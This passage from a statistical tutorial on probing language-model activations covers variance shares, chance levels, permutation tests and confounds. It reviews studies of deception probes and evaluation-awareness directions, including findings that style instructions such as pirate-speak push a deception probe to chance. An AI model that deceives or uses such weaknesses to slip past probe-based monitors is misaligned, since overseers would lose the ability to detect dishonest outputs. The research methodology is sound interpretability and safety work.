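| One fact about a city | 17.0% | 29.3% | ROC area near 1 |
| Counting over two cities | 3.3% | 11.6% | ROC area near 1 |
| Counting over five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% | ROC area about 0.8 |
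| Arithmetic with one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% | Well |
| Arithmetic with three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% | Poorly |

The top component's variance share is a poor guide to how well true and false statements can be separated. They are almost perfectly separable for both joined facts and two-city counting, but the share is nine times as large for joined facts. One-step arithmetic and five-city counting have nearly equal shares, yet the probe does much better on the arithmetic. Five-city counting has an ROC area of 0.82 at this layer, which would correspond to a d of about 1.3 if the projections were normal.

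Dataset design probably explains part of the difference in shares. Simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" follow a fixed template and vary little except in their names, so truth can account for much of their variance. Equations and lists of five cities vary in many more ways, which raises the total variance and lowers the share due to truth. More varied statements would therefore shrink the truth direction's share even if the model stayed the same.

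Some studies of truth directions choose a layer by the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, summed or averaged over all dimensions. For equal groups, this ratio is S²/4. It therefore increases with the fraction of variance that the labels explain in the whole space, and is as sensitive as S to unrelated variation. Poulis and colleagues found that the ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks.

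They also calculated shares of a narrower total, the truth-related variance in a mixture of affirmative and negated statements. At layer 7, about 38% of this variance lay along a direction whose meaning reverses under negation, so that true negated statements fall on the same side as false affirmative ones. Only about 10% lay along a general direction, which separates true from false statements of both kinds. At layer 12 each direction accounted for about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction accounted for more than the other. Even variance related to the label can therefore lie along directions that fail on slightly different sentences.

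Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, found another direction with a small share, this time for a graded quality. The data were 636 short sentences, each scored from −5 (despair) to +5 (calm and compassion). At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a linear regression on the activations explained 78% of the variance in the scores of held-out sentences. The regression's direction accounted for 4.8% of the variance in the activations, compared with an average of 0.05% for a random direction in that 2,048-dimensional space. Removing the direction cut the explained variance in the scores to 27%. The drop may be inflated, because Zhao appears to have fitted the direction to all the sentences, including the test sentences.

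In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) claim more generally that concepts tend to lie in low-variance directions. They tested 27 word-level concepts, such as verb tense, in 17 models without chat training. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the final-layer activations of paired words and compared the resulting vector with the principal components of the model's unembedding matrix, which turns the last activation into a score for every possible next token.

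Their measure is how far down the list of components one must go to capture half of the concept vector's squared length. On average, the components up to that point held 93% of the unembedding variance. For random vectors the figure was still 76%, because most directions have low variance when a few components hold most of it. The fair comparison is therefore with random directions. On their main measure, concept vectors lay more in the low-variance components than random vectors did in 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions were two Llama models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

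This is limited evidence for small variance shares, because the components describe the model's output vocabulary rather than its activations. A direction could have low variance in the unembedding matrix and high variance in the residual stream. The concepts are also single words and grammatical forms, which may be stored differently from a behaviour such as sycophancy. The results for truth and state of mind are more direct evidence, though they come from a few models and from directions that the researchers fitted to their labels.

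### What the top component contains instead

If the concept direction carries 1% of the variance, other directions carry the remaining 99%. When the PCA includes every token of a text, the top component is often due to a very small number of tokens.

#### Massive activations

At a few tokens, a few coordinates of the residual stream have values far larger than all the others. Researchers call these massive activations. The feed-forward steps of early layers produce them, and they help make certain tokens, often the first in the text, attract attention from later tokens when no other token is more relevant.

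Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how these values affect PCA on ordinary tokens from Wikipedia articles. Their figures below are for Pythia-160M, a small research model with 12 layers, numbered here from 1. For comparison, they also ran the same text through three copies of the model with random weights.

| Recorded after | Top share, trained | Top share, untrained |
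|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 9.8% | 4.4–4.6% |
| Layer 2 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 3 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layers 4 to 8 | 90.8–93.3% | 3.7–4.9% |
| Layer 10 | 78.1% | 4.1–4.6% |
| Layer 12 | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| Final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

Training therefore creates the dominant component. The final normalisation rescales each token's vector to a common size, which shrinks the outliers and lowers the top component's share almost to the untrained level. In this model, the share has a high plateau across the middle layers, even though the texts are encyclopaedia articles with no contrast set. A researcher could easily mistake such a plateau for the layers where the model represents the concept being studied.

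A very small fraction of tokens can produce such shares. As with two groups, a fraction p of tokens at a distance M from the rest adds p(1 − p)M² to the variance along one line. In the Llama-3.1-8B sample, first tokens were at most 1.3% of the total. To account for 97% of the variance, tokens that rare need to be about 50 times as far from the rest as an ordinary token typically is from the mean. Delisle and Tan tested this by repeating the PCA without the first token of each sequence.

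| Model | Top share, all tokens | Top share without first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Excluding the first token of each sequence nearly eliminated the top component's dominance in GPT-2 and Llama, but it made little difference in Pythia and Qwen, so later tokens must also contribute to the dominant component in those models. The result for Llama also depends on the special marker it normally receives at the start of a text. Without the marker, the top component still accounted for 91% of the variance after Delisle and Tan excluded the first token.

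Recording only the last token of each text, as the sycophancy researchers do, avoids the massive activations at the start, but in some models later tokens can have them too. If one of the 200 replies ended on a token whose activation was 50 times as far from the others as their typical spread, the top component's share of the variance would be about 93%.

The top component can have a large variance without being informative about the text. Delisle and Tan replaced its value in Llama with the average over all tokens, and the model's prediction error rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they instead used the average for each token's position, the error returned to 2.60, even though this average contains no information about the particular text. GPT-2 behaved almost the same way. In Qwen, the position average reduced the error only from 8.44 to 4.44, well above the normal 2.58, perhaps because the outliers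 are not always in the same positions.

Any measure that adds up variance over the whole space has the same weakness. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation from a limited number of learned features, and found that one for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but failed to explain a third of the variance outside the top component. Similarly, the second component's share is below 1% in the middle layers of Pythia-160M, but at layer 5 it accounts for about 11% of the variance left after the first component is removed.

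#### A signal shared by many contrasts

Subtracting one prompt's activation from another's cancels whatever is the same in both, including many of these outliers, but the top component can still be something other than the concept. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied six things a prompt can lead a model to represent about its situation, such as whether someone is testing it, how capable it is and how much is at stake. For each, they used 200 pairs of prompts that contained the same question in opposite framings. For example, one framing was that the answer would be scored, and the other was that a friend was asking casually.

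Li and colleagues calculated the mean difference for each of the six contrasts and ran PCA on the results. The top component accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance. This large share does not establish that the six contrasts are all versions of one thing, because the directions of probes trained on the same contrasts were nearly perpendicular, with no cosine larger than 0.25 in absolute value. In the larger Qwen models, each probe was also at least 99% accurate. They conclude that the top component is a general signal that the prompt has been modified, and that the six specific directions exist alongside it.

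The second half of this conclusion has better support than the first. Both prompts in a pair contain added framing, so a signal that only reflects the presence of added framing should largely cancel in the subtraction. Some other shared difference, such as in formality or seriousness, might remain. A common shift would also disappear if the PCA centred the six vectors, unless its size or sign varied between contrasts.

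The top component can have a high share even when the six differences have nothing in common, because PCA gives more weight to longer vectors. If the six differences were perpendicular and one was four times as long as each of the others, that one would account for 16/21, or 76%, of the total without centring. The cosines between the six raw differences would be high for a shared signal and near zero for a single long vector, so they would distinguish the two cases. Scaling all six to the same length before the PCA would also help, by removing the effect of length.

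### When the share is informative

For a single behaviour, the variance share is most useful when it is computed from paired differences that are well matched and balanced in order. It then shows whether one direction can stand in for the individual differences, which matters when using a single vector for all texts. The share should be read alongside the cosine between the top component and the difference of means. Suppose the sycophancy researchers find a share of 60% at layer 16. If the cosine is 0.95, most pairs differ along nearly the same line, which is also the line between the groups. If the cosine is 0.1, the pairs differ mainly in something that averages out between the groups, possibly reply length. Im and Li's corrigibility data resembled the second case, with the groups separated in a direction nearly perpendicular to the top component.

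For a set of many concepts, the share of variance that each component of their mean vectors explains indicates how many broad axes the concepts have in common. The result depends on which concepts are in the set. A list with twenty words for sadness and two for joy would have different components from a balanced list, even in the same model.

A high top share in pooled activations is mainly a reason to check for outliers. The simplest check is to exclude the few tokens with the largest norms and repeat the PCA. If the share drops from 90% to 5%, those tokens caused the high share. If it stays high, a histogram of the projections, coloured by label, will show whether the component is related to the concept. A low share is no reason to reject a layer, because truth can be read well from 1% of the variance.

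The fraction S²/(S² + 4), reported alongside d, is a more direct measure of how much of the variation in a set of texts a concept accounts for. If d rises at a layer while this fraction falls, the concept is becoming easier to read as other variation grows. All of these shares need to be compared with a chance level, because even random vectors have a top component with 100 pairs in 4,096 dimensions.

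## Overfitting, chance levels and confounded prompts

Cohen's d needs a chance level too. Suppose the researchers label a random 100 of their 200 replies "sycophantic" and the rest "candid", then compute the difference-of-means direction. If they measure d along that direction on the same replies, it will be well above zero, although the labels mean nothing. With 4,096 dimensions, it could be as high as 9.

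### Why random groups separate

The means of two random groups differ slightly in every dimension. Each difference is small compared with the spread of the data, but the difference-of-means direction combines them all into one gap.

To work out how large d gets, take two groups of n examples from the same distribution, with covariance Σ. Let Δ̂ be the difference between their sample means.

1. Each sample mean has covariance Σ/n, so Δ̂ has covariance 2Σ/n. Its squared length, which is the squared gap along the fitted direction, averages 2 tr Σ / n.
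2. The within-group variance along the fitted direction is about Δ̂ᵀΣΔ̂ / ‖Δ̂‖². The numerator averages 2 tr(Σ²)/n and the denominator 2 tr Σ / n, so the variance is roughly tr(Σ²) / tr Σ.
3. Dividing the squared gap by this variance gives d² ≈ (2/n) × (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²).

The last factor is the effective dimension r, a count of how many directions carry appreciable variance. It equals the full number of dimensions if they all vary equally and independently, and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. The chance level is therefore

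d ≈ √(2r/n).

With n = 100, the chance level is about 9 for r = 4,096 and 1 for r = 50. Lowering it to 0.5 would take about 33,000 replies per group for r = 4,096 and 400 for r = 50.

In *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013) draw two samples of 50 from the same 1,000-dimensional Gaussian distribution and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. The samples look well separated along the classifier's direction. Along the difference of means, the formula gives a d of about 6.3 for samples of this size and dimension.

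Probes and the Fisher discriminant can overfit even more, because they favour directions in which the sample happens to have little spread. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) describes the extreme case, called data piling. Once there are about as many dimensions as examples, some directions have no within-group variance. Along such a direction, all the sycophantic replies in the sample project to one value and all the candid replies to another, so s = 0 and d is infinite. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) notes that the piling direction with the widest gap between the groups depends too heavily on its training data to classify new data well.

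### How the chance level changes with depth

The effective dimension r differs between layers, so the chance level does too. If the top component has a share p of the within-group variance, r can't exceed 1/p². With 100 replies per group, the chance level is at most 0.28 in a layer with p = 50%, but could be as high as 2.8 in a layer with p = 5%. Massive activations can change p this much within a few layers if the recorded tokens include them. In-sample d, measured on the examples that determined the direction, can therefore rise with depth just because the variance spreads over more directions.

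Held-out d, measured on new examples, has an expected value of zero when the groups don't differ. It still depends on r when they do, because noise tilts the fitted direction away from the true one. Let δ be the d that unlimited data would give. If the variance along the true direction is typical of the directions that noise produces, then

in-sample d ≈ √(δ² + 2r/n) and held-out d ≈ δ² / √(δ² + 2r/n).

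The table applies these formulas with n = 100 per group.

| Effective dimension r | In-sample d, no real difference | In-sample d, δ = 2 | Held-out d, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.63 | 2.10 | 1.91 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 1.79 |
| 400 | 2.83 | 3.46 | 1.15 |
| 4,096 | 9.05 | 9.27 | 0.43 |

The concept is equally separable in every row, but the layers with a large r look best by in-sample d and worst by held-out d. Held-out d is still the better number to report because it measures how well this particular direction sorts new replies. But a dip in held-out d may only mean that the layer needs more examples. With 1,000 examples per group, held-out d for r = 400 rises from 1.15 to 1.83.

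Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, compare a fixed set of concept examples with N random ones and confirm that the variance of the resulting direction falls roughly as 1/N for several fitting methods, including the difference of means. However, adding examples to one group has limited value if the other group is also a sample. With 100 sycophantic replies and an unlimited supply of candid ones, the squared error in Δ̂ would fall by only about half, because the error in the sycophantic mean would remain.

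### Procedures for separating d from chance

#### Splitting the data

The researchers can use five-fold cross-validation, splitting the data by question. They should average the five values of d rather than pool the projections, because each fold has a slightly different direction. They must use only the training folds for any tuning. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) applies this rule to every neuron, direction and setting that its procedure selects. The rule also applies to the choice of layer, since the best of many layers scores well partly by luck.

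Related texts belong in the same fold, because separating them can make d too high or too low. If the training data include a paraphrase of a test reply with the same label, the direction already reflects that reply's peculiarities, and d is too high. Separating the two replies to one question makes d too low. For example, if the sycophantic reply is in the training set and the candid one is in the test set, the direction tilts slightly toward their shared topic, which raises the candid reply's projection. A held-out d clearly below zero is often a sign that such pairs were separated.

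In some data sets, examples are related in more than one way. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), each trial combines a concept with a prompt context. The study fits its direction on trials that pair 50 of the concepts with 15 of the context clusters, and scores it on trials that pair the other 50 concepts with the other 15 clusters, so the score can't benefit from concepts or contexts seen during fitting. If every concept appeared in every context, this design would leave half the trials unused.

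Splitting the data also shows how stable the direction is. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fits a direction on each half of 100 items, and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.82. If their errors are independent, each has a cosine similarity of about 0.91 with the direction that unlimited data would give.

#### Shuffling the labels

A permutation null shows what the whole procedure yields when the labels carry no information. Wei and colleagues' method has these steps:

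1. Fit the direction on the real labels and compute d.
2. Shuffle the labels. For paired texts, swap the two labels in a random half of the pairs.
3. Fit a new direction on the shuffled labels and compute d along it, using the same procedure as in step 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 1,000 times. If k shuffles give a d at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,001.

The most common mistake is to keep the original direction and shuffle only the labels used for scoring. With 100 replies per group, the shuffled values of d then have a standard deviation of about 0.14 around zero, so an in-sample d of 9 from meaningless labels would look more than 60 standard deviations above chance.

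Shuffling is also safer than estimating r and applying the formula. The covariance matrix of 200 replies has at most 199 nonzero eigenvalues, so it can't reveal a large r. In the example with r = 4,096, the estimated r would be about 190, which would give a chance level of 1.9 instead of 9.

Even a correct permutation test of d can be significant when the groups have the same mean. Wei and colleagues drew 50 examples from a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian and 50 from a heavier-tailed distribution with the same mean. A t-statistic, which is proportional to d for groups of equal size, was much larger for the real labels than for most shuffled ones, but the raw gap between the means was not. This happens because each example shifts the fitted direction toward itself, and longer vectors shift it more. With the real labels, the vectors in each group have similar lengths, so their projections are similar.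 Shuffling mixes long and short vectors within each group, which increases the spread and lowers d.

Standardising can also mislead in the opposite direction. For individual features of a sparse autoencoder, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that a standardised difference looks larger under random labels than under real ones, so it tests the raw difference instead. The sycophancy researchers could run the permutation test on both d and the raw gap. If only d is significant, the groups probably differ in spread. Held-out d is less affected because the test replies don't influence the direction.

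#### Comparing with random directions

Random unit vectors are an easy baseline to beat. If δ is 3 and all 4,096 dimensions vary equally, the true d along a random direction is typically about 3/64, or 0.05, which is less than the sampling error with 100 replies per group. The comparison is more useful when random directions separate the groups well. If they typically give a d of 1, the groups differ in many dimensions at once, and a broad difference such as format or length is a likely cause.

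Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, uses both shuffled labels and random directions as controls, and compares each result with the spread of the control values as well as their average. The two controls differ more in spread than in average, so a score that is unusual under one can be ordinary under the other.

### Chance levels for the variance share

With only 100 difference vectors, the top component of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions must have at least 1% of the variance, not 1/4,096 (0.02%). If the noise has equal variance in every direction, random-matrix theory puts the share at about (1 + √(4,096/100))² / 4,096, or 1.3%.

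In real activations, the top component can easily explain half the variance even when the groups don't differ, so a useful null has to keep this ordinary variation and remove only the concept.

Kumar (2026) attempted this with Google's Gemma 3 models in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. Kumar used three contrast sets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive replies. The deceptive replies were false answers requested by the system prompt in one set, lies within a role-play in another, and replies that contradicted the model's own estimated belief in the third. Kumar ran PCA on the differences between honest and deceptive activations, then repeated it 1,000 times, each time reversing the signs of randomly chosen differences. The ratios below divide the original top eigenvalue by the 95th percentile of the top eigenvalues from the sign-flipped runs, so a ratio above 1 would count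 as significant.

| Contrast set | Top share, 4B model | Ratio, 4B | Top share, 27B model | Ratio, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 16.2% | 0.860 | 90.2% | 0.989 |
| Role-play | 86.7% | 0.998 | 70.7% | 0.991 |
| Belief contradiction | 79.8% | 0.798 | 61.4% | 0.985 |
| All three | 84.6% | 0.985 | 76.1% | 1.000 |

No component was significant in either model. Kumar concludes that deception doesn't form a significant linear subspace, and that its signal comes from many weak features.

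This test could hardly have detected anything, for the same reasons that centring is a problem with paired differences. Without centring, every sign-flipped data set has the same eigenvalues as the original, so every ratio is 1.000. Centring removes the consistent part of the contrast from the original data but almost nothing from the sign-flipped data. The original eigenvalue can therefore exceed the flipped ones only by chance, and a more consistent contrast tends to lower the ratio. In the earlier example of closely matched pairs, where the concept axis had 69% of the variance, the ratio would be about 0.002.

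Kumar doesn't say whether the PCA centred the differences. It probably did, because seven of the eight ratios are below 1.000, which can't happen without centring.

On that assumption, if the ratio is ρ, the paired d along the top component is at most about √((1 − ρ)/ρ). This limit is 0.05 for role-play in the 4B model and 0.1 for instructed false answers in the 27B model, so the components with 87% and 90% of the variance have almost nothing to do with the average difference between honest and deceptive replies. For the lowest ratio, 0.798, centring must have removed at least a fifth of the leading eigenvalue. This requires a paired d of at least 0.5 along the uncentred top component, which is far too large to be due to chance with 800 pairs.

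Kumar also rejects the idea of a single deception direction, partly because the top principal component gave an ROC area of only 0.61 to 0.80 for instructed false answers. But a logistic regression probe also scores replies along a single direction, and Kumar's probes reached at least 0.998 on the same task. A single direction can therefore separate these replies well, but it isn't the direction of greatest variance.

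Sign flips are a valid null for the length of the mean difference, which they do change. For the variance share, a better comparison would be the differences between pairs of honest replies to the same question. If the top component also explains 80% of the variance in those differences, its share for honest and deceptive pairs is not evidence of a deception direction.

### Real separation of the wrong thing

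Cross-validation and label shuffling can rule out chance as the cause of a separation, but they can't rule out a confound that consistently differs between the two sets of prompts. If every sycophantic reply is longer than its candid partner, the difference in length will also appear in the test folds and disappear when researchers shuffle the labels, just as a difference in sycophancy would.

#### The instruction to act

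When opposite system prompts create the contrast, the instruction alone can separate the groups. Kumar's instructed false answers allow a partial test of this, because 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" replies, depending on the model, still contained the correct answer. A probe that detects false answers should do worse on these failed lies. The probe's ROC area was nearly the same for both kinds of reply, at 0.998 for successful lies and 0.999 for failed ones in the 4B model, and 1.000 and 0.998 in the 27B model.

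The check for the correct answer was a crude text match, so it put some replies in the wrong category, but these errors are unlikely to hide a large difference. Kumar concludes that the probe detects that the model is working under a deceptive prompt, whether or not it goes on to deceive. The probe's signal might still be an internal intention to deceive, or only a trace of the instruction. The wording of the replies can't explain the result in the two larger models, where a classifier based on word frequencies did slightly worse than chance. In all four models, probes reached ROC areas above 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers. Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing a probe, out of concern that early layers reflect the system prompt.

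In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared instructed deception with spontaneous deception, where the prompt doesn't tell the model to deceive. The scenarios gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct an incentive to deceive, and another model judged whether each reply was honest. Averaged over the reply, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, while random directions would have about 0.01. At the last token before the reply, the cosines were only 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission.

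Luikham trained probes on spontaneous deception, and they classified instructed replies with 98% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive replies. Probes trained on instructed deception reached 89% at best on spontaneous replies, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous replies. When distinguishing fabrication, omission and honesty, the probe trained on instructed deception correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

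One would expect this asymmetry if instructed replies contain two cues, the instruction and the deception, while spontaneous replies contain only the deception. A probe trained on the instructed set can rely on either cue. Luikham suggests other explanations, including noisier labels in the spontaneous set. Whatever the cause, the cosines of about 0.5 suggest that instructed deception shares something with spontaneous deception but is an incomplete substitute for it.

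#### Wording, format and style

Noël studied evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that someone is testing it. The contrast sets paired each of six framings that present a prompt as an evaluation with each of six that present it as ordinary use, keeping the task text identical. This gave 36 directions for each of ten small open models. Two directions from the same pair of framings, fitted on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for two directions from different pairs.

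The first figure is weaker evidence of a reliable direction than it would normally be, because the task text was identical in both conditions. Only the framing could differ, so a single task was enough to recover almost the same direction. With a contrast set from another study, whose items varied in wording, one item gave a cosine of just 0.14 with the full direction. Close matching removes irrelevant variation from the difference, including the variation in wording that would average out the effect of any one phrase.

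The examples used for scoring can also be confounded. Noël and several earlier studies score their directions on a set of 400 items, in which the "testing" items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" items are real user requests. Noël found that the two types can largely be told apart by surface form, and that a direction with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. Using held-out data doesn't prevent this, because the format differs in the same way in every split.

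Kumar tested the effect of style by adding instructions such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate" to both the honest and the deceptive prompts. The probe for the 27B model had an ROC area of 0.993 on ordinary replies, but averaged 0.485 over eight styles, which is about chance. The probe for the 4B model averaged 0.759 over the styles.

After training on four of the styles, the probe for the 27B model averaged 0.983 on the other four, but much of this recovery came from a change of layer. The new probe used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 a probe trained only on ordinary replies already averaged 0.921 on the same four styles. Both layers separated ordinary replies almost perfectly, so the original contrast set did not reveal that layer 27 was far more sensitive to style.

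#### Word cues behind a high d

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) investigated features that researchers would normally select for their high d. They used sparse autoencoders with at least 16,384 features each, and compared 1,000 texts containing step-by-step reasoning with 1,000 ordinary web texts. For each feature, they took its highest activation in each text and computed d between the two groups. The mean d of the top 100 features was between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and data set.

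Selecting the highest-scoring features can't explain values this high. With 1,000 texts per group, the standard error of d is about 0.045 when the groups don't differ, so the best of 16,384 meaningless features would reach only about 0.18. The features do distinguish the two kinds of text, but a feature that only detects the word "therefore" would too, so a high d doesn't show that a feature represents the concept.

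Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or phrases into the ordinary texts. Between 45% and 90% of the selected features responded, depending on the configuration. This range counts effects as small as d = 0.2 and uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words, so it is somewhat generous. In the main experiments, the inserted words alone produced a d of 0.8 or more in 23 to 66 of each 100 features.

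For 248 of the features that didn't respond, a language model proposed what each feature might detect and wrote counterexamples. Some counterexamples contained no reasoning but still activated the feature, and others paraphrased reasoning so that the feature no longer activated. Many features activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or on formal academic phrasing. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

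Those criteria are strict, because a feature could be useful for detecting reasoning even if an extensive search finds a few texts that it misclassifies. The results also concern only single features, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model could represent reasoning across many features. Still, the results show that a feature can have a large d, far above chance, and mostly detect phrases.

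#### Matched controls

The best protection is to vary the suspected cause separately from the behaviour. If length is the concern, the researchers can collect long and short versions of both sycophantic and candid replies, in equal numbers. Length then contributes nothing to the difference between the group means. Similar designs work for other causes:

| Suspected cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Topic | Use the same questions in both groups |
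| Wording | Use many phrasings of each instruction, and test on phrasings absent from the training data |
| Format | Use each format equally often in both groups |
| Instruction | Give every example the same prompt, and label the replies by what the model did |

When new data aren't available for fitting, the researchers can still test the existing direction. In the earlier example, the sycophantic replies had a mean projection of 9 and the candid ones a mean of 3. Suppose the sycophantic replies are also 20 words longer. The researchers could write candid replies with 20 extra words and project them onto the same direction. If their mean rises from 3 to 8, length alone can account for 5 of the 6 units. If it stays near 3, length doesn't explain the gap. Raw gaps are better than d for this comparison because d also depends on the spread of the projections, which may differ between the two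 sets of replies.

#### Transfer to a differently built contrast set

Matched controls only cover causes that the researchers have thought of. A second contrast set, built by another method, can reveal other causes. The researchers fit the direction on the first set, fix its sign, and compute d on the second without refitting. To see how much separation was possible, they also need to fit a direction on part of the second set and compute its d on the rest.

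On Kumar's three sets, each probe for the 27B model had an ROC area of about 1 on its own kind of deception, but some did much worse on other kinds. The probe for instructed false answers scored 0.147 on replies that contradicted the model's belief. If the projections were normally distributed, this would correspond to a d of about −1.5, with the deceptive replies on the honest side. The role-play probe scored 0.774 on instructed false answers, but the probe for instructed false answers scored only 0.460 on role-play.

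Kumar attributes the failures to different kinds of deception having different directions, and reports that retraining at the target set's best layer didn't help on average. The retraining result is hard to assess because Kumar gives an average of 0.60 for the 27B model before retraining, while the published transfer scores average 0.42. Confounds in the contrast sets could also cause the failures, and transfer scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

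Successful transfer is more informative if the two sets don't share a flaw. A direction from one pair of opposite system prompts may work on another pair only because both contain instructions. For sycophancy, a suitable second set would be replies the model gave without a system prompt, which human readers have labeled by whether the model agreed with the user's mistake.

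## Choosing a peak layer from the depth profile

The sycophancy researchers can plot the held-out d for each of the 32 layers against layer number to get a depth profile. Researchers usually then pick the peak layer, where d is highest, and report it as the place where the model represents the concept. But the highest of 32 noisy values tends to overstate the true separation, and the peak might be ten layers away with another set of questions.

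### Shapes of depth profiles

Profiles often start near chance. If every prompt ends in the same token, that token's embedding is identical for both groups, so separation can appear only after attention brings in information from earlier in the text.

Some profiles climb until late in the model. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) tracks probes for five citation fields across layers. The probes' ROC area tends to rise with depth for the DOI (a document's permanent identifier) and the authors, with rank correlations between layer and area of 0.76 and 0.60. For the year, it tends to fall, with a correlation of −0.52. The p-values for these trends are too small because they are calculated as if neighbouring layers were independent observations, but the shape of the profile clearly depends on the target.

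Other profiles level off. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model separates prompts that draw a derailed response from prompts that don't. Its balanced accuracy is 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stays between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. The peak, 0.866, is barely higher than the accuracy at dozens of other layers.

In many depth profiles, separation falls in the last layers, likely because these layers turn the activation into a prediction of the next token. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that the best single layer for a truth probe lies at 64% to 80% of the depth in each of seven sizes of Qwen2.5. With 100,000 labelled examples, using the best layer instead of the last one lowers the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085.

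The shape of the depth profile also depends on which prompts are contrasted. *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts that ask for the correct option in a multiple-choice question with prompts that ask for the wrong ones. These separate best in the middle layers. In preliminary trials, a classifier could distinguish Chinese and English versions of an instruction in layers from shallow to deep. Prompts for a direct answer and prompts for reasoning before the answer separated best in the middle and late layers.

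### Profiles with several peaks

Henry's Concept Allocation Zone study, the source of the separation measure S, found that many depth profiles have more than one peak. It covers 35 models from eight families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. Each concept has 250 pairs of texts. Henry computed S and the top component's share of variance at each layer from the pooled activations at the last token of every text. The figures below come from version 2 of the paper (August 2026), which retracts several claims of version 1 (May 2026).

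Henry divides each profile of S into regions, called concept allocation zones:

1. Find every local peak that rises above the dips beside it by at least 0.5% of the profile's maximum.
2. Put a boundary at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks.
3. Merge neighbouring regions if the dip between them is shallower than 3% of the maximum.

On average, a concept has 2.20 regions in a model. The regions cover every layer and each profile has at least one, so the average profile has a little over one extra peak. The count depends on the threshold. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, the seven concepts have seven regions in total at a threshold of 10% and ten at 0.5%.

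Some of the smaller dips could be noise. If the two texts in a pair are unrelated, then with 250 pairs and a d of 3 along the difference of means, the standard error of S at one layer is about 3%, which is as large as the shallowest dips that separate regions. Such dips can still be real because neighbouring layers share much of their sampling error, but Henry hasn't validated the thresholds against known boundaries.

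S and the variance share can peak at different depths. For the concept of causation in OPT-2.7B, a 32-layer model, S peaks at 3%, 12% and 72% of the depth. The variance share peaks at about 25% and is already falling by 72%. A researcher who picked the layer with the highest variance share would therefore choose one near a dip in S, between its second and third peaks.

The peaks of a single concept also have different directions. In 34 cases with a shallow and a deep peak, the mean cosine between the two difference-of-means directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Version 1 described an abrupt transition between two encodings, but version 2 withdraws that claim and leaves open whether one direction changes gradually.

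The exact depths are less certain than the existence of several peaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the pairs for the seven concepts. When Henry repeated the analysis on four models with pairs from 14 different generators, the peaks moved by a median of 9.4 percentage points, or three layers in a 32-layer model. After Henry rebuilt the data set with the full 250 pairs for version 2, the credibility peak in GPT-2-XL moved from layer 29 to layer 45, and the average number of regions fell from 3.4 to 2.20. A further problem is that most of the moral valence pairs contrast good with bad instead of presence with absence. Human raters checked ten of these pairs and judged none to be clean.

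How closely models agree on the order in which concepts peak also depends on how the main peak is defined. Version 1 reported that the order is similar across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.47 with the consensus order. In version 2, the correlation is 0.43 if the main region is the one with the tallest peak, but 0.05 if it is the one with the highest score, which combines the peak's prominence, the region's width and the variance share.

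Henry now considers all seven of the study's advance predictions unconfirmed, including one about where removing a direction works best. One independent researcher did the study and acknowledges that independent replication would be stronger evidence. Still, the study gives good reason to look at the whole curve before choosing one layer.

### Why the highest value is too high

Suppose the true d is 2 at all 32 layers, and the researchers measure it on 50 held-out examples per group. The standard error at each layer is

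√(2/n + d²/4n) = √(0.04 + 0.02) ≈ 0.245.

If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 32 values would average about 2.5, which is 2.07 standard errors above the true value. A d of 2.5 implies 89% accuracy for a threshold midway between the two class means, but the true accuracy is 84%.

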